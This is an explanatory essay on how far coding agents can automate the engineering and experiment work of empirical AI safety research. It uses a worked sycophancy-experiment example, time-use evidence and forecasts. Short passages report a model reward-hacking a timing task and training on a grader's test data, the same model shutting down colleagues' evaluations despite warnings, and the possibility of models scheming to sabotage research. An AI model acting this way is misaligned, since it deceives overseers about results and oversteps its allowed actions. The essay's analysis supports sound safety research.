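# Automating the engineering and experiment work of empirical AI safety research

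## What counts as the engineering and execution layer of a safety experiment?

Empirical AI safety research tests claims about the safety of AI systems by running experiments on real models. It differs from conceptual work, which argues about what advanced systems might do, and from purely mathematical work, which proves results about idealised agents. Most of the experiments study language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

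The experiments take several forms. In an evaluation, researchers run a model on a set of test cases to measure a capability or tendency, such as how often it complies with requests to write malware. Interpretability researchers study the model's internal workings. If they suspect that certain artificial neurons drive deceptive answers, they can switch those neurons off and see whether the deception stops. In safety training experiments, researchers train the model, for example on refusals of dangerous requests, and then check whether it still refuses reworded requests. Some groups also build misaligned models on purpose. They might train a small model to pursue a hidden goal, to test whether an auditing method detects a flaw they know is there.

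The execution layer is the part of a research project between choosing a question and interpreting the result. It involves writing, running and debugging a good deal of software, then turning the output into tables. The rest is research judgment, which means choosing the question, deciding what would count as evidence and working out what a result means.

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, do a growing share of the execution. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the output over many steps. For example, it can write a script, run it, read the error message and try again without human input in between.

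### A constructed experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a fine-tuning method makes an open model less sycophantic without making it worse at math. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A sycophantic model tends to agree with a user's false beliefs, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

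The researcher prepares three data mixes, which combine examples of polite disagreement with ordinary conversation in different proportions. The researcher also picks three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and three random seeds. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order in which the model sees the examples, so changing the seed repeats a run with everything else the same. Covering every combination takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 training runs. A set of runs that differ only in chosen settings is called a sweep.

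Repeating each setting with three seeds guards against the common mistake of reporting a chance result as a real one. In the blog essay *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, Liu points out that when training uses human feedback, two runs with identical settings but different seeds can end far apart. Arithmetic on graphics chips can add more noise. If one seed lowers sycophancy by four percentage points and another raises it by one, a researcher who ran only the first would report an improvement that may not exist.

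The experiment needs three main pieces of code. The training pipeline turns data and a starting model into a trained model. The evaluation harness presents test cases to a model, collects its answers and scores them. The analysis code turns the scores into averages, error bars and charts. The harness uses a held-out test, a set of questions that the researcher keeps out of the training data. If test questions leak into training, the model may score higher only because it has memorised the answers.

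Suppose the held-out test contains 500 factual questions, which each model answers twice, once in plain form and once after the user has stated a false belief about the answer. Each model also answers 500 mathematics problems, which brings its total to 1,500 answers. The harness runs the same tests on the starting model, without the new training, for comparison, so it collects and scores 42,000 answers from 28 models.

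The table lists the whole project from question to written claim.

| Step | Execution layer? |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the question | No |
| 2. Decide what counts as evidence: the measure of sycophancy, the loss in mathematics that would be acceptable, the models to compare against | No, though the choices end up as code |
| 3. Choose the open model and the settings for the sweep | Mostly no |
| 4. Collect or generate training examples and assemble the three mixes | Yes |
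| 5. Assemble the held-out test and remove any overlap with the training data | Yes |
| 6. Write the training pipeline | Yes |
| 7. Write the evaluation harness | Yes, except for the rule that decides what counts as agreeing |
| 8. Try everything on one short run and fix what breaks | Yes |
| 9. Launch the 27 runs, watch them and restart those that fail | Yes |
| 10. Score the 28 models | Yes |
| 11. Average over seeds, compute error bars, draw the charts | Yes |
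| 12. Read a sample of raw answers to see whether the scores are believable | Partly |
| 13. Decide what the result means and what to try next | No |
| 14. Write the claim | No, apart from formatting tables and charts |

The second column is based on a rough test. A step belongs to the execution layer if a competent outsider could check it against a specification the researcher wrote beforehand, without needing an opinion on what the result will mean. An outsider could check in this way whether 27 runs used the right mixes and learning rates, but not whether 500 factual questions are a fair sample of the situations in which people want a model to disagree with them.

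Record-keeping is also part of the layer, although lists of steps rarely include it. Liu describes a researcher who finds a file of "final" results and assumes it came from the latest code, when it came from a run three weeks earlier, before an important bug fix. A careful person could keep track of 27 runs by hand, but in a sweep of 10,000, which is Liu's own example, only automatic logging can link a number to the run that produced it.

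The layer is part of a project and doesn't correspond to a particular job. Liu reports that the old division between researchers who have ideas and engineers who implement them has largely broken down in AI safety, and that Anthropic recruits "research engineers" who do both. In a small group, one person may well do all fourteen steps.

CORE-Bench comes close to isolating one part of this layer. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it, a model receives a published paper's code and data and must rerun them to see whether it gets the same results. The question and interpretation are already settled and most of the experiment is already built, so the remaining work is to get someone else's code running and check the output. The sycophancy experiment requires more because its code doesn't exist yet.

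### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks and ask which tasks a machine can do. In the United States, their standard source is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database of about 1,000 occupations. It is too coarse for AI research. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) is an occupation whose first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". That could describe almost anything such a researcher does.

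Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of over sixty tasks for this one field. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, drew up the list in June 2026 from a literature review and their own brainstorming. The tasks are grouped into six categories that follow the research cycle. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a short reference entry on the proposal, names them as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

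Each category has inputs and outputs. For example, the input to "run" could be a benchmark with its supporting code, and the output could be a set of final results. "Run" has three parts: monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the systems that serve models to the public reliable. Each part consists of single tasks.

The three researchers considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development instead, but decided against it partly because tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared in every stage. The execution layer is a useful unit in safety research for the same reason. An interpretability study and a sycophancy study address different questions, but both require someone to load a model, feed it inputs, record the outputs and diagnose failed runs.

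Each task in the list also has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it. The table paraphrases the scale and applies it to writing the evaluation harness, one step of the sycophancy experiment.

| Rating | Meaning | Writing the evaluation harness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher writes all the code |
| 1, marginal | AI is an occasional convenience and the work goes on as before | The researcher asks a chatbot for the name of a library function |
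| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI completes functions that the researcher has begun |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI writes the question loader and then the scorer, each on request, and the researcher fits them together |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The researcher describes the two tests, and an agent returns a working harness for review |
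| 5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent builds the harness and puts it to use, and nobody checks it |

The ratings are the three researchers' own estimates, and Epoch AI calls the exercise "quite subjective". The proposal appeared in a newsletter with a disclaimer that its posts don't necessarily reflect the views of Epoch AI as a whole. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report from September 2026, Anthropic applied the scale to records of its own research and development and put 26% of the work at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and no area that the company measured had reached level 5. Those shares can't be read as a rating of safety experiments because they cover all of Anthropic's AI development. Safety is a small part of that work, and in one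 sample week in July it took about 6% of the computing power that the company used for AI research and development.

The sycophancy experiment sorts easily into the six categories. Choosing the question is "decide". Choosing the measure, the comparison and the settings of the sweep is "design". Assembling the data and writing the pipeline and the harness are "build", and launching, watching and scoring the models are "run". Averaging over seeds, drawing charts and deciding what the averages mean are all "analyse", and writing up the claim is "communicate". The execution layer covers "build", "run" and the mechanical part of "analyse", which here is the averaging and charting. It leaves out some of what Epoch AI includes in "run", because Epoch AI's list describes a frontier lab, and a researcher who rents a few chips for a week has no large cluster or public service to maintain.

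Epoch AI's researchers split a task whenever its parts might plausibly be automated at very different times. "Analyse" is an obvious candidate for splitting. Suppose the starting model solves 60% of the 500 problems in the mathematics test and a fine-tuned model solves 58%. The standard error of a single score, the usual measure of how much the score would vary if the researcher drew a different 500 problems, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A program can compute that. But no formula can determine whether a less sycophantic model is worth a possible loss of two percentage points in mathematics, since that depends on what the model is for.

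Other accounts of AI research divide the work differently, which matters when comparing their claims. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, count safety and security research as part of AI research and development, which they divide into four stages: ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing results. They include collecting data and writing and debugging code under "designing experiments". A claim that AI now does much of the design work would therefore be much stronger in Epoch AI's terms than in theirs. Participants in an earlier study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, grouped analysing results with forming hypotheses and separated both from implementation tasks such as coding and debugging.

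### Where code and judgment mix

Some of the disagreement comes from the work itself, because several decisions in an experiment involve both code and judgment. The clearest example is how to measure sycophancy, where two reasonable measures differ by only a line or so of code. One is the share of all 500 questions on which the model endorses the user's false belief. The other uses only the questions that the model gets right when the user offers no opinion, and counts how many of those answers change to match the user's view.

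Two bug-free programs for measuring sycophancy can still give opposite answers about whether fine-tuning reduced it. Suppose the first measures how often a model endorses the user's false belief across all 500 questions, and the second counts only the questions that the model gets right when the user states no belief. The starting model gets 400 of these plain questions right. It abandons 120 of those answers when the user disagrees, and it endorses the false belief on 80 of the 100 questions it got wrong. The first measure is therefore 200 out of 500, or 40%, and the second is 120 out of 400, or 30%. Fine-tuning makes the model less likely to abandon a correct answer, but also less accurate. It now gets only 300 plain questions right, abandons 60 of those answers, and endorses the false belief on 150 of the other 200. The first measure rises to 42% (210 out of 500), while the second falls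 to 20% (60 out of 300). Which measure the researcher should report depends on whether sycophancy means endorsing the user's false beliefs or abandoning correct answers.

The rule for what counts as agreeing is also both an implementation detail and part of the definition of the concept under study. If the model replies "You may be right, though most sources say otherwise", the harness has to score that reply somehow. A researcher who has a coding agent write the scoring code without saying how to treat such replies in effect lets the agent define the concept. Unlike a scoring bug, that choice would not show up when someone checks the code for errors.

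Choosing a baseline to compare the trained models against raises a similar difficulty. The starting model is the natural choice and requires no extra training, but perhaps any further training would have shifted the answers. To rule that out, the researcher could fine-tune the same model only on ordinary conversation, with the same three learning rates and three seeds, which adds nine runs. Another possible baseline is the starting model with an instruction to correct users' mistakes. If that instruction lowers sycophancy as much as the fine-tuning does, the method is much less interesting, even though every figure for the 27 runs is correct. Recognizing that the claim needs either comparison takes research judgment, while adding it takes at most an afternoon of engineering and some computing time.

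Even running the experiment requires judgment. At the highest learning rate, the model might produce nonsense on one of the three seeds, which whoever is monitoring the runs will probably mistake for a crashed job. The code could drop that run, restart it with a new seed, or count it as a failure of the method. Restarting until three runs succeed would make an unstable setting look reliable.

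## How much of a safety researcher's time goes on engineering?

Safety researchers who run their own experiments probably spend half or more of their time on engineering, though the evidence is limited. It consists of interviews, informal surveys and advice from mentors, and most of it predates the spread of coding agents. Nobody seems to have recorded how a group of safety researchers spend their hours.

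### Epoch AI's 2024 interviews

The most careful account, Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), covers AI researchers in general. Owen interviewed eight of them for an hour each about their daily work and how much of it AI might take over. Four had helped develop large language models at frontier labs or on leading open-source projects. The other four worked on improving models after their main training, on new architectures and algorithms, or on interpretability. Two of the eight were mainly managers.

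Six participants stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that these take little time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Owen gives no figure for planning because it overlaps with reading other people's work and designing experiments. If a researcher building a prototype gets an odd result, guesses at the cause and runs a small experiment to test the guess, that work could count as either debugging or research.

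Most of the figures that participants did give were answers to a hypothetical question. Owen described a sample task: take an existing language model, replace its attention mechanism (the part that relates each word of a text to the others) with a "sparse" version that needs less computation, then fine-tune the model and measure its performance. Participants estimated how much of their time they would save if AI could do such tasks on its own. One, who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, said 60%. Another said "hours or days in a multi-month project". In a three-month project with about 60 working days, one day is less than 2% of the time and five days are about 8%. Five of the eight participants were broadly closer to the first answer and three to the second.

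The second participant, who gave the low answer, thought the sample task was simple and said the harder bugs are those where the code runs without an error but the results are wrong. So the two answers measure how much of each person's work resembles a well-specified experiment, which is only part of engineering. The low answer doesn't mean that the second participant did little engineering. A third participant put debugging at about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure. That is a share of coding time, so it can't be compared directly with the 60%. If coding took half of the working week, debugging would take 35% of it.

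Eight people are too few to establish an average, though their answers can show that researchers differ. Owen found them through publications, professional contacts and referrals, and did not choose them based on whether they worked on safety. Owen also calls the estimates approximate and speculative. Seniority complicates the estimates further, because the more senior participants described doing less engineering as they took on management.

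### What safety researchers report

Two informal sources report what safety researchers said about their own work. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* covers 22 responses to a questionnaire released in March 2022 by people who wanted to build AI tools for the field. *What is it like doing AI safety work* describes the working days of ten researchers, interviewed around the same time. The table gives the most specific answers from people who do experiments.

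| Researcher | Reported time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondent in interpretability | 70–75% on coding and debugging | Only the time spent on interpretability |
| Survey respondent who runs reinforcement-learning experiments | 50% on programming experiments, 20% on reading, 15% on ideas | Working time, with wide variation between weeks |
| Alex Turner, who does both theory and experiments | Six hours of coding, one of reading, one or two of conversation | A day of empirical work |
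| Ethan Perez, who experiments on language models | One month of brainstorming, one to six of implementation, one of final experiments and writing | Calendar time on a project |

Turner's six hours are 67% to 75% of a day of empirical work, and Perez's implementation phase takes between a third and three quarters of a project. These figures agree fairly well, but they come from four people and are shares of different things (a day, a project and one kind of work).

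They are also weak evidence about the field as a whole. The survey's respondents spent most of their time reading, writing, brainstorming and discussing ideas. One spent 60% of their time thinking. Many people in AI safety did conceptual work in 2022, so an average over all of them would be a poor guide to how empirical researchers spend their time.

Perez returned to the subject in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, a guide for people he mentors, where he writes that execution takes the "vast majority" of the time on a project. His execution phase is broader than the execution layer, however, because it includes studying each result and deciding what to run next. The guide also rates what makes a strong collaborator, giving "getting ideas to work quickly" a weight of 70%, which is not a share of time. That weight consists of 45 points for implementation speed and 25 for the ability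 to get things to work, compared with 20 for driving the project's direction. Hughes and Perez repeat the 70% figure in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* as a reason to share better software tools.

Perez gives execution more weight for newcomers, because the mentor has often already chosen the question. A junior researcher therefore probably spends more time on engineering than the mentor does. But Dan Hendrycks, interviewed in early 2022 while still a PhD student, already did little coding because he spent so much of his time managing other people's projects. Time is also a poor measure of importance. The reinforcement-learning respondent gave ideas the smallest share of time among the three activities but thought they probably had the highest impact.

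### Differences between kinds of safety work

Perez advises researchers to try an idea in its easiest form first, so his sequence roughly ranks methods by how much engineering they need. Researchers start by sending 10 to 100 messages to a chat model and rewording the prompt when the answers go wrong. They then add worked examples to the prompt, and after that they generate several answers to each question and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest. Fine-tuning comes later because finding good settings can take some work. Reinforcement learning is generally a last resort because the runs take longer, use more computing power and need more complicated code.

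By this ranking, prompt-based evaluations should need the least engineering, at least in the early stages. A researcher can learn something about sycophancy in an hour without writing any code. A study that needs thousands of scored answers takes more engineering, and one that also needs human data takes more still. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, described building the interface and underlying software for experiments with paid contractors, then monitoring the contractors' work to make sure they understood the task.

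Interpretability doesn't fit into the ranking, and Perez excludes it from his advice. The survey's interpretability respondent said coding new ideas was slow and "quite a slog", partly because they worked alone. A lone researcher who has been away from one part of a codebase for some time has to relearn it before changing anything, while in a team someone has usually worked on that part more recently.

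The work within a single project can also change over time. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes a team working on parameter decomposition, an interpretability method that tries to split a network's weights into simpler parts. The team had spent most of its time running sweeps on toy models (tiny networks built for study), looking at metrics and charts to work out what was going wrong, then running more sweeps or changing the training method. There were always more sweeps to run, because the team had more than 20 possible loss functions (formulas for the error that training tries to reduce) and other training details to test.

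Two months later the author added a correction. The team had moved to real models, and its jobs now took more than three hours, whereas its earlier sweeps had finished in under an hour. The metrics were also less clear, so the researchers spent more of their effort thinking about which variants made sense. The author's estimate of the speedup from better agent tooling fell from 3–5 times to 1.5–2 times. This is one person's impression of one project, but it suggests that time shares from toy experiments won't apply to larger ones, even within the same line of research.

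### Hands-on time and waiting

Longer jobs take days to finish but don't necessarily take up anyone's working hours. Suppose each of the 27 training runs in the sycophancy sweep takes two hours, and the researcher has three chips that each handle one run at a time. The sweep then takes 18 hours, but launching and checking it might take only half an hour of the researcher's time. Turner's account of an empirical day would include the half hour, while Perez's account of a project would include all 18 hours.

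Perez organises his work around this gap. He advises keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so that a researcher can run one overnight, read the results in the morning and write the next one during the day. For longer runs, he suggests using a smaller model or testing on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of the full set. Waiting then takes up very little working time, but it still limits the researcher to about one round of results a day, however quickly the code gets written.

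Some runs need attention while in progress. One of Owen's participants described "babysitting training runs" as very labour-intensive, and another kept a large spreadsheet of planned jobs, which took time to fill in. Participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task. Much safety research outside the frontier labs probably involves experiments closer to this size, where a failed run wastes an hour or two and the researcher can start it again.

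### Whether agents have changed the shares

The most prominent recent figure is an assumption that coding took 50% of Anthropic researchers' time before agents. It comes from Kwa (2026), a July 2026 note that estimates how much agents raise those researchers' output, published by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Kwa describes the figure as "roughly the median of what people I ask find reasonable", reports substantial uncertainty about it, and recommends that a fuller analysis vary it. The figure also covers Anthropic's researchers in general, whose work may differ from that of a safety team.

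The share since agents arrived is even less certain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In Kwa's model, that increase is consistent with coding having fallen to 17% of researchers' time or risen to 83%. At 17%, each hour of coding would produce about 23 times as much as before, and researchers would move their freed hours to other work. At 83%, each hour would produce about five times as much, and researchers would code for longer because the extra code is worth having. Anthropic could narrow this range by measuring how its researchers spend their time.

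METR's survey of February to April 2026 asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, how they divided their working time between activities. The published results are about gains from AI, and METR says it lacked the capacity to analyse everything it collected, including the time allocations. Those answers would need careful handling, because the most common warning sign in the data was a time allocation that added up to at least 150% of a person's working time, even on the lowest reading of their answers. METR also used a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded.

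Comparisons with earlier years must account for changes in the work itself. In a separate study of open-source developers, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. If researchers now use agents for work they would once have skipped, the share of their time spent coding could stay the same even if what they do in that time has changed a lot.

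*Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, from the training programme BlueDot Impact, already recommends that newcomers with 30 hours for a project leave all the coding to AI and spend their time choosing experiments, forming hypotheses and writing. It also recommends that they ask the model for a summary of its code and keep questioning it until they are confident that the code runs the experiment they intended. This would reduce the time they spend writing code, but questioning the model is engineering work too. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that automation could shift people towards checking that experiments are designed correctly and have run correctly.

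### What a time-use study would record

Owen proposed measuring researchers' time through screen recording or something similar. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to track it and outside groups to build the tracking software. Agent logs could supply part of the data with less effort. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, provided by seven technical staff, and compared how long the staff spent on tasks to an AI model's estimate of how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. Transcripts don't capture reading, meetings or whiteboard work, though, so they can't show what share of a whole working week goes on engineering.

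A good study would follow researchers through whole projects, because they spend their time very differently in a month of brainstorming than in a month of implementation. It would record each person's seniority and the kind of experiment. It would separately time writing code by hand, instructing an agent, checking the agent's work, debugging, reading raw outputs and deciding what to run next. It would also need a rule, set in advance, for classifying ambiguous work, such as debugging that turns into research. Experiment running time would be recorded separately, along with what the researcher did while the experiment ran.

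The study also needs a rule for counting parallel work. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's warning that its measurements of time per task were unreliable for developers who used several agents at once. If a researcher supervises three agents for an hour while reading a paper, a diary that counts the full hour for each activity will show four hours of work. The study could instead record one hour of the researcher's time and log the three agent sessions separately.

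## Why is engineering expected to be automated before ideas and interpretation?

The eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 broadly agreed that AI would take over implementation before hypothesis formation. The usual argument is that engineering is easier to check. A program runs or fails, often within seconds, while the value of a research question may take months to become clear. People who make this argument also point out that example code is plentiful, that the work is digital and divides into parts, and that little is lost when an attempt fails. Some of these premises are stronger than others, and some also apply to work on ideas.

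### How well the premises hold up

If an agent building the sycophancy harness misspells the name of a data column, it gets an error message and can correct the mistake at once, whereas a researcher who picks a dull question gets no such message. This difference shrinks later in the experiment, because a two-hour training run gives its feedback only after two hours, and some bugs never cause an error.

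Fast checks also make training possible. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For coding, the developer can supply a broken program and a set of tests, let the model try thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass, without anyone reading them. To train a model to choose research questions, the developer would have to pay experts to rate its choices or wait to see how the research turned out.

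Results in Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview fit this pattern. On a task of making language-model training run faster, Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of 52 times, compared with 34 times for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic equates a speedup of four times with four to eight hours of skilled human work. But when Anthropic surveyed 18 people on the model's strengths and limitations, the major weaknesses they reported included taste, verification and managing ambiguous week-long tasks.

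This evidence is skewed, however, because progress is easier to see in skills that can be scored automatically. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) arrange AI research tasks on a ladder from engineering, through conducting experiments and ideation, to strategy and leadership. They found benchmarks for the first two rungs but knew of none for the others, so a model could get much better at ideation without any benchmark showing it.

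A weaker premise is that models have more examples of engineering to learn from. Public repositories contain a great deal of working code, often with tests and a history of bug fixes, but published papers also contain plenty of ideas. However, papers usually leave out the ideas that researchers rejected and why, which a model would need to learn how researchers choose. Safety is also a young field with fewer examples of any kind, though most of the code in a safety experiment looks like ordinary machine-learning code.

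Engineering differs from ideas work more in how easily it can be divided than in being digital, since reading and forming hypotheses need no laboratory either. One agent can write the training pipeline while another writes the harness, and the 27 runs in the sweep don't depend on each other. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that most tasks could be split into eight-hour pieces, which would let a coordinating model finish projects far longer than any single agent could handle. This guess is least plausible for what Toner and colleagues call "messy" tasks, which have imprecise specifications, need a lot of context or have no clear measure of success, so whoever splits them up has to understand the whole project first.

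An agent's failures usually do little harm when it works on a copy of the code and can try again, but they can do more when it has access to shared machines. When a researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation, the model took down similar evaluations that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. A bad research idea normally wastes more effort than a bug because someone has to build and run an experiment to find out that it is bad. As engineering takes less effort, though, so does testing an idea, and this difference shrinks.

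### Carlsmith on which safety research people can evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the checking argument to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear measure improved, such as how often a model cheats on a task.
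- In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether an explanation fits the data and what it predicts. Mathematics belongs here too, because people have good methods for checking proofs.
- In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue, because no test or proof is available when they have to judge the work. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and futurism.

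He considers much of alignment research normal science, including interpretability and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. People have a good record of evaluating normal science. He also thinks that researchers can inspect and alter a model far more easily than a brain, that experiments run at computer speed, and that they often need less computing power than research to make models more capable.

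Good evaluation makes automation safer as well as easier. If people can't judge a model's output, the model may learn to flatter their biases or cheat on the evaluation without anyone noticing. In capabilities research, such a mistake might ruin a training run, which the company can repeat, but a mistake in the argument that a powerful model is safe to use might be impossible to undo. Carlsmith therefore wants to automate the testable work first and use it to improve evaluation of the rest. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on whether hearing two AI systems debate helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone.

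His argument doesn't quite establish that engineering comes before ideas. He separates work that people can test from work that they can't, regardless of the thinking involved. He counts Einstein's theory of relativity as testable, although it was a great conceptual breakthrough. Interpreting a sycophancy experiment is also normal science on his account, because a rival interpretation usually predicts something that another experiment could check. Execution can still be checked more quickly and clearly, but that is a difference of degree. He also isn't sure that conceptual research will prove harder to automate in practice, since it doesn't have to wait for experiments. And his optimism about evaluation depends on the models not scheming, that is, not secretly sabotaging the research or withholding good work to pursue their own aims.

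### Hobbhahn's case for starting now

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that researchers shouldn't wait for models that can do everything. He distinguished between pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a procedure that people have designed, and research automation, in which AI also supplies the ideas. He thought many safety pipelines were already within reach of the models of the time, but was much more sceptical about research automation.

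He considers this urgent because different kinds of work can be automated at different times. Waiting wastes whatever the current model could have contributed and leaves the next model less safe than it might have been. Some preparation, such as building infrastructure or changing how an organisation works, also takes months however capable the models are. He recommends building pipelines that can use a new model on the day it arrives, and writing well-specified project proposals and measures of success for later models to work with.

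He expects evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) to be among the easier areas because they are narrow and structured. Monitoring should also benefit early, since a researcher can improve a monitor by trying many small changes to its prompt or training data. In interpretability, he expects agents to manage variations on an existing method long before they invent a new one. He puts the study of deliberately misaligned models among the harder areas because its purpose is insight.

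Hobbhahn predicted that AI would automate research in stages, first handling well-scoped projects of 30 minutes, then four hours, then projects of eight hours or more that needn't be well scoped, and finally projects lasting months. The quality of its ideas would rise at each stage. The results for Mythos Preview suggest that a model can do well on long tasks while still struggling with loosely scoped ones. Its scores passed Anthropic's 40-hour mark on two of the three automatically scored tasks that had one, but the people surveyed still listed ambiguous week-long tasks as a weakness.

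### Objections and replies

A program can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. In the training-speed task, Mythos Preview once moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, so the timed part only had to look up an answer. In a forecasting task, it found the test data that the grader used and trained on it. Both are examples of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

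The usual reply to this objection is to add checks. Anthropic's software scanned every transcript for cheating, the company excluded the invalid attempts, and people reviewed all the top-scoring ones. Such checks work when someone knows what cheating would look like, but deciding that takes research judgment. The objection therefore narrows the work expected to be automated first, but doesn't reverse the order. That work includes writing and running code, but not confirming that the code tests the claim.

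A more serious challenge is that ideas and engineering may be automated at the same time wherever a problem is outcome-gradable, meaning an agreed measure can score progress automatically. An agent can then try an idea, read the score and try another. When outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning task, it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, build and test the four. Anthropic's agents also proposed ideas and outperformed two human researchers in a safety experiment on an outcome-gradable problem.

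Defenders of the expected order can point to the outside test, where Mythos Preview judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little, drew overconfident conclusions and ran short of time. Anthropic warns that the task was unusually easy to verify. Some people at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe suspected that this is true of most tasks automated so far, in which case fast progress on them would only mean reaching the next obstacle sooner. Neither side disputes that checking matters, so for safety research the distinction between checkable and uncheckable work is more useful than the one between engineering and ideas. Most safety questions don't come with an agreed score, and someone has to decide what a good one would measure.

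Other sceptics accept that engineering will be automated first but doubt that it matters much. If a shortage of engineers were holding AI research back, they argue, the rich labs would already have hired more of them, so the limits must be computing power and the judgment of senior researchers. The reply is that agents offer labour that no company can hire, because they work around the clock, at high speed and in as many copies as the company can afford. One estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, put the cost of 50 copies, each active a quarter of the time, at about $400,000 a year. Engineers can also save scarce computing power by making experiments more efficient. The objection also applies mainly to rich labs, since small safety groups can't hire at will and their experiments are often cheap to run.

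### Will capabilities research speed up first?

If the work that is easiest to check is automated first, automation may favour capabilities research over safety research. A forecast from January 2026, which gives no dates, predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does.

The forecaster scored five areas of each kind on seven factors, from 1 to 10, with higher numbers meaning that automation should speed the area up more easily. The factors and their weights are:

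- clear feedback (2.5)
- progress limited by labour rather than computing power (2.5)
- reliance on engineering rather than insight (1.5)
- short tasks (1.0)
- commercial incentive (0.5)
- low risk from scheming (0.4)
- available data (0.2)

An area's overall score is the weighted average of its seven ratings. The table shows the three factors with the most weight.

| Research area | Clear feedback | Limited by labour | Engineering over insight | Overall |
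|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | | | | |
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act as an agent) | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.50 | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | 9.12 | 5.25 | 6.23 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | 6.00 | 3.88 | 8.86 | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.75 | 6.21 |
| Pre-training algorithms | 7.50 | 2.12 | 6.12 | 5.37 |
| **Safety** | | | | |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 3.62 | 7.62 | 7.56 | 5.93 |
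| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 4.38 | 8.12 | 6.06 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | 3.88 | 7.88 | 4.56 | 5.53 |
| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people judge AI output) | 3.88 | 6.75 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | 1.38 | 10.00 | 1.50 | 4.04 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Pre-training algorithms are the exception among the capabilities areas because the forecaster thinks computing power limits them heavily.

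The result depends almost entirely on feedback. Without the feedback factor, capabilities research averages 6.0 and safety research 5.9. Removing only the scheming factor leaves a gap of about 0.9. The forecast is therefore only as reliable as its feedback ratings, which average 7.5 for capabilities and 3.4 for safety. These are rough judgments that combine the forecaster's own ratings with those of three AI models, with somewhat more weight on the forecaster's.

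The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and describes the model as highly uncertain and sensitive to the weights. The model leaves out how easily work can be done in parallel and what happens when researchers move between fields. A general jump in AI ability could also speed up every area at nearly the same time.

One reader questioned the feedback ratings. As models improve, capabilities researchers may need week-long tests to find out whether a change helps with week-long tasks, while many safety questions will still allow short tests. Capabilities researchers could look for a quicker substitute, as they already have in pre-training, where they can check how well a model predicts text. If good substitutes are hard to find for other abilities, capabilities research's advantage in feedback would shrink.

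### What developers have reported so far

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview mostly supports the expectation that engineering will be automated before ideas and interpretation. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that the model had independently made major research contributions. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than first thought. Some were "reliable execution of a human-specified approach".

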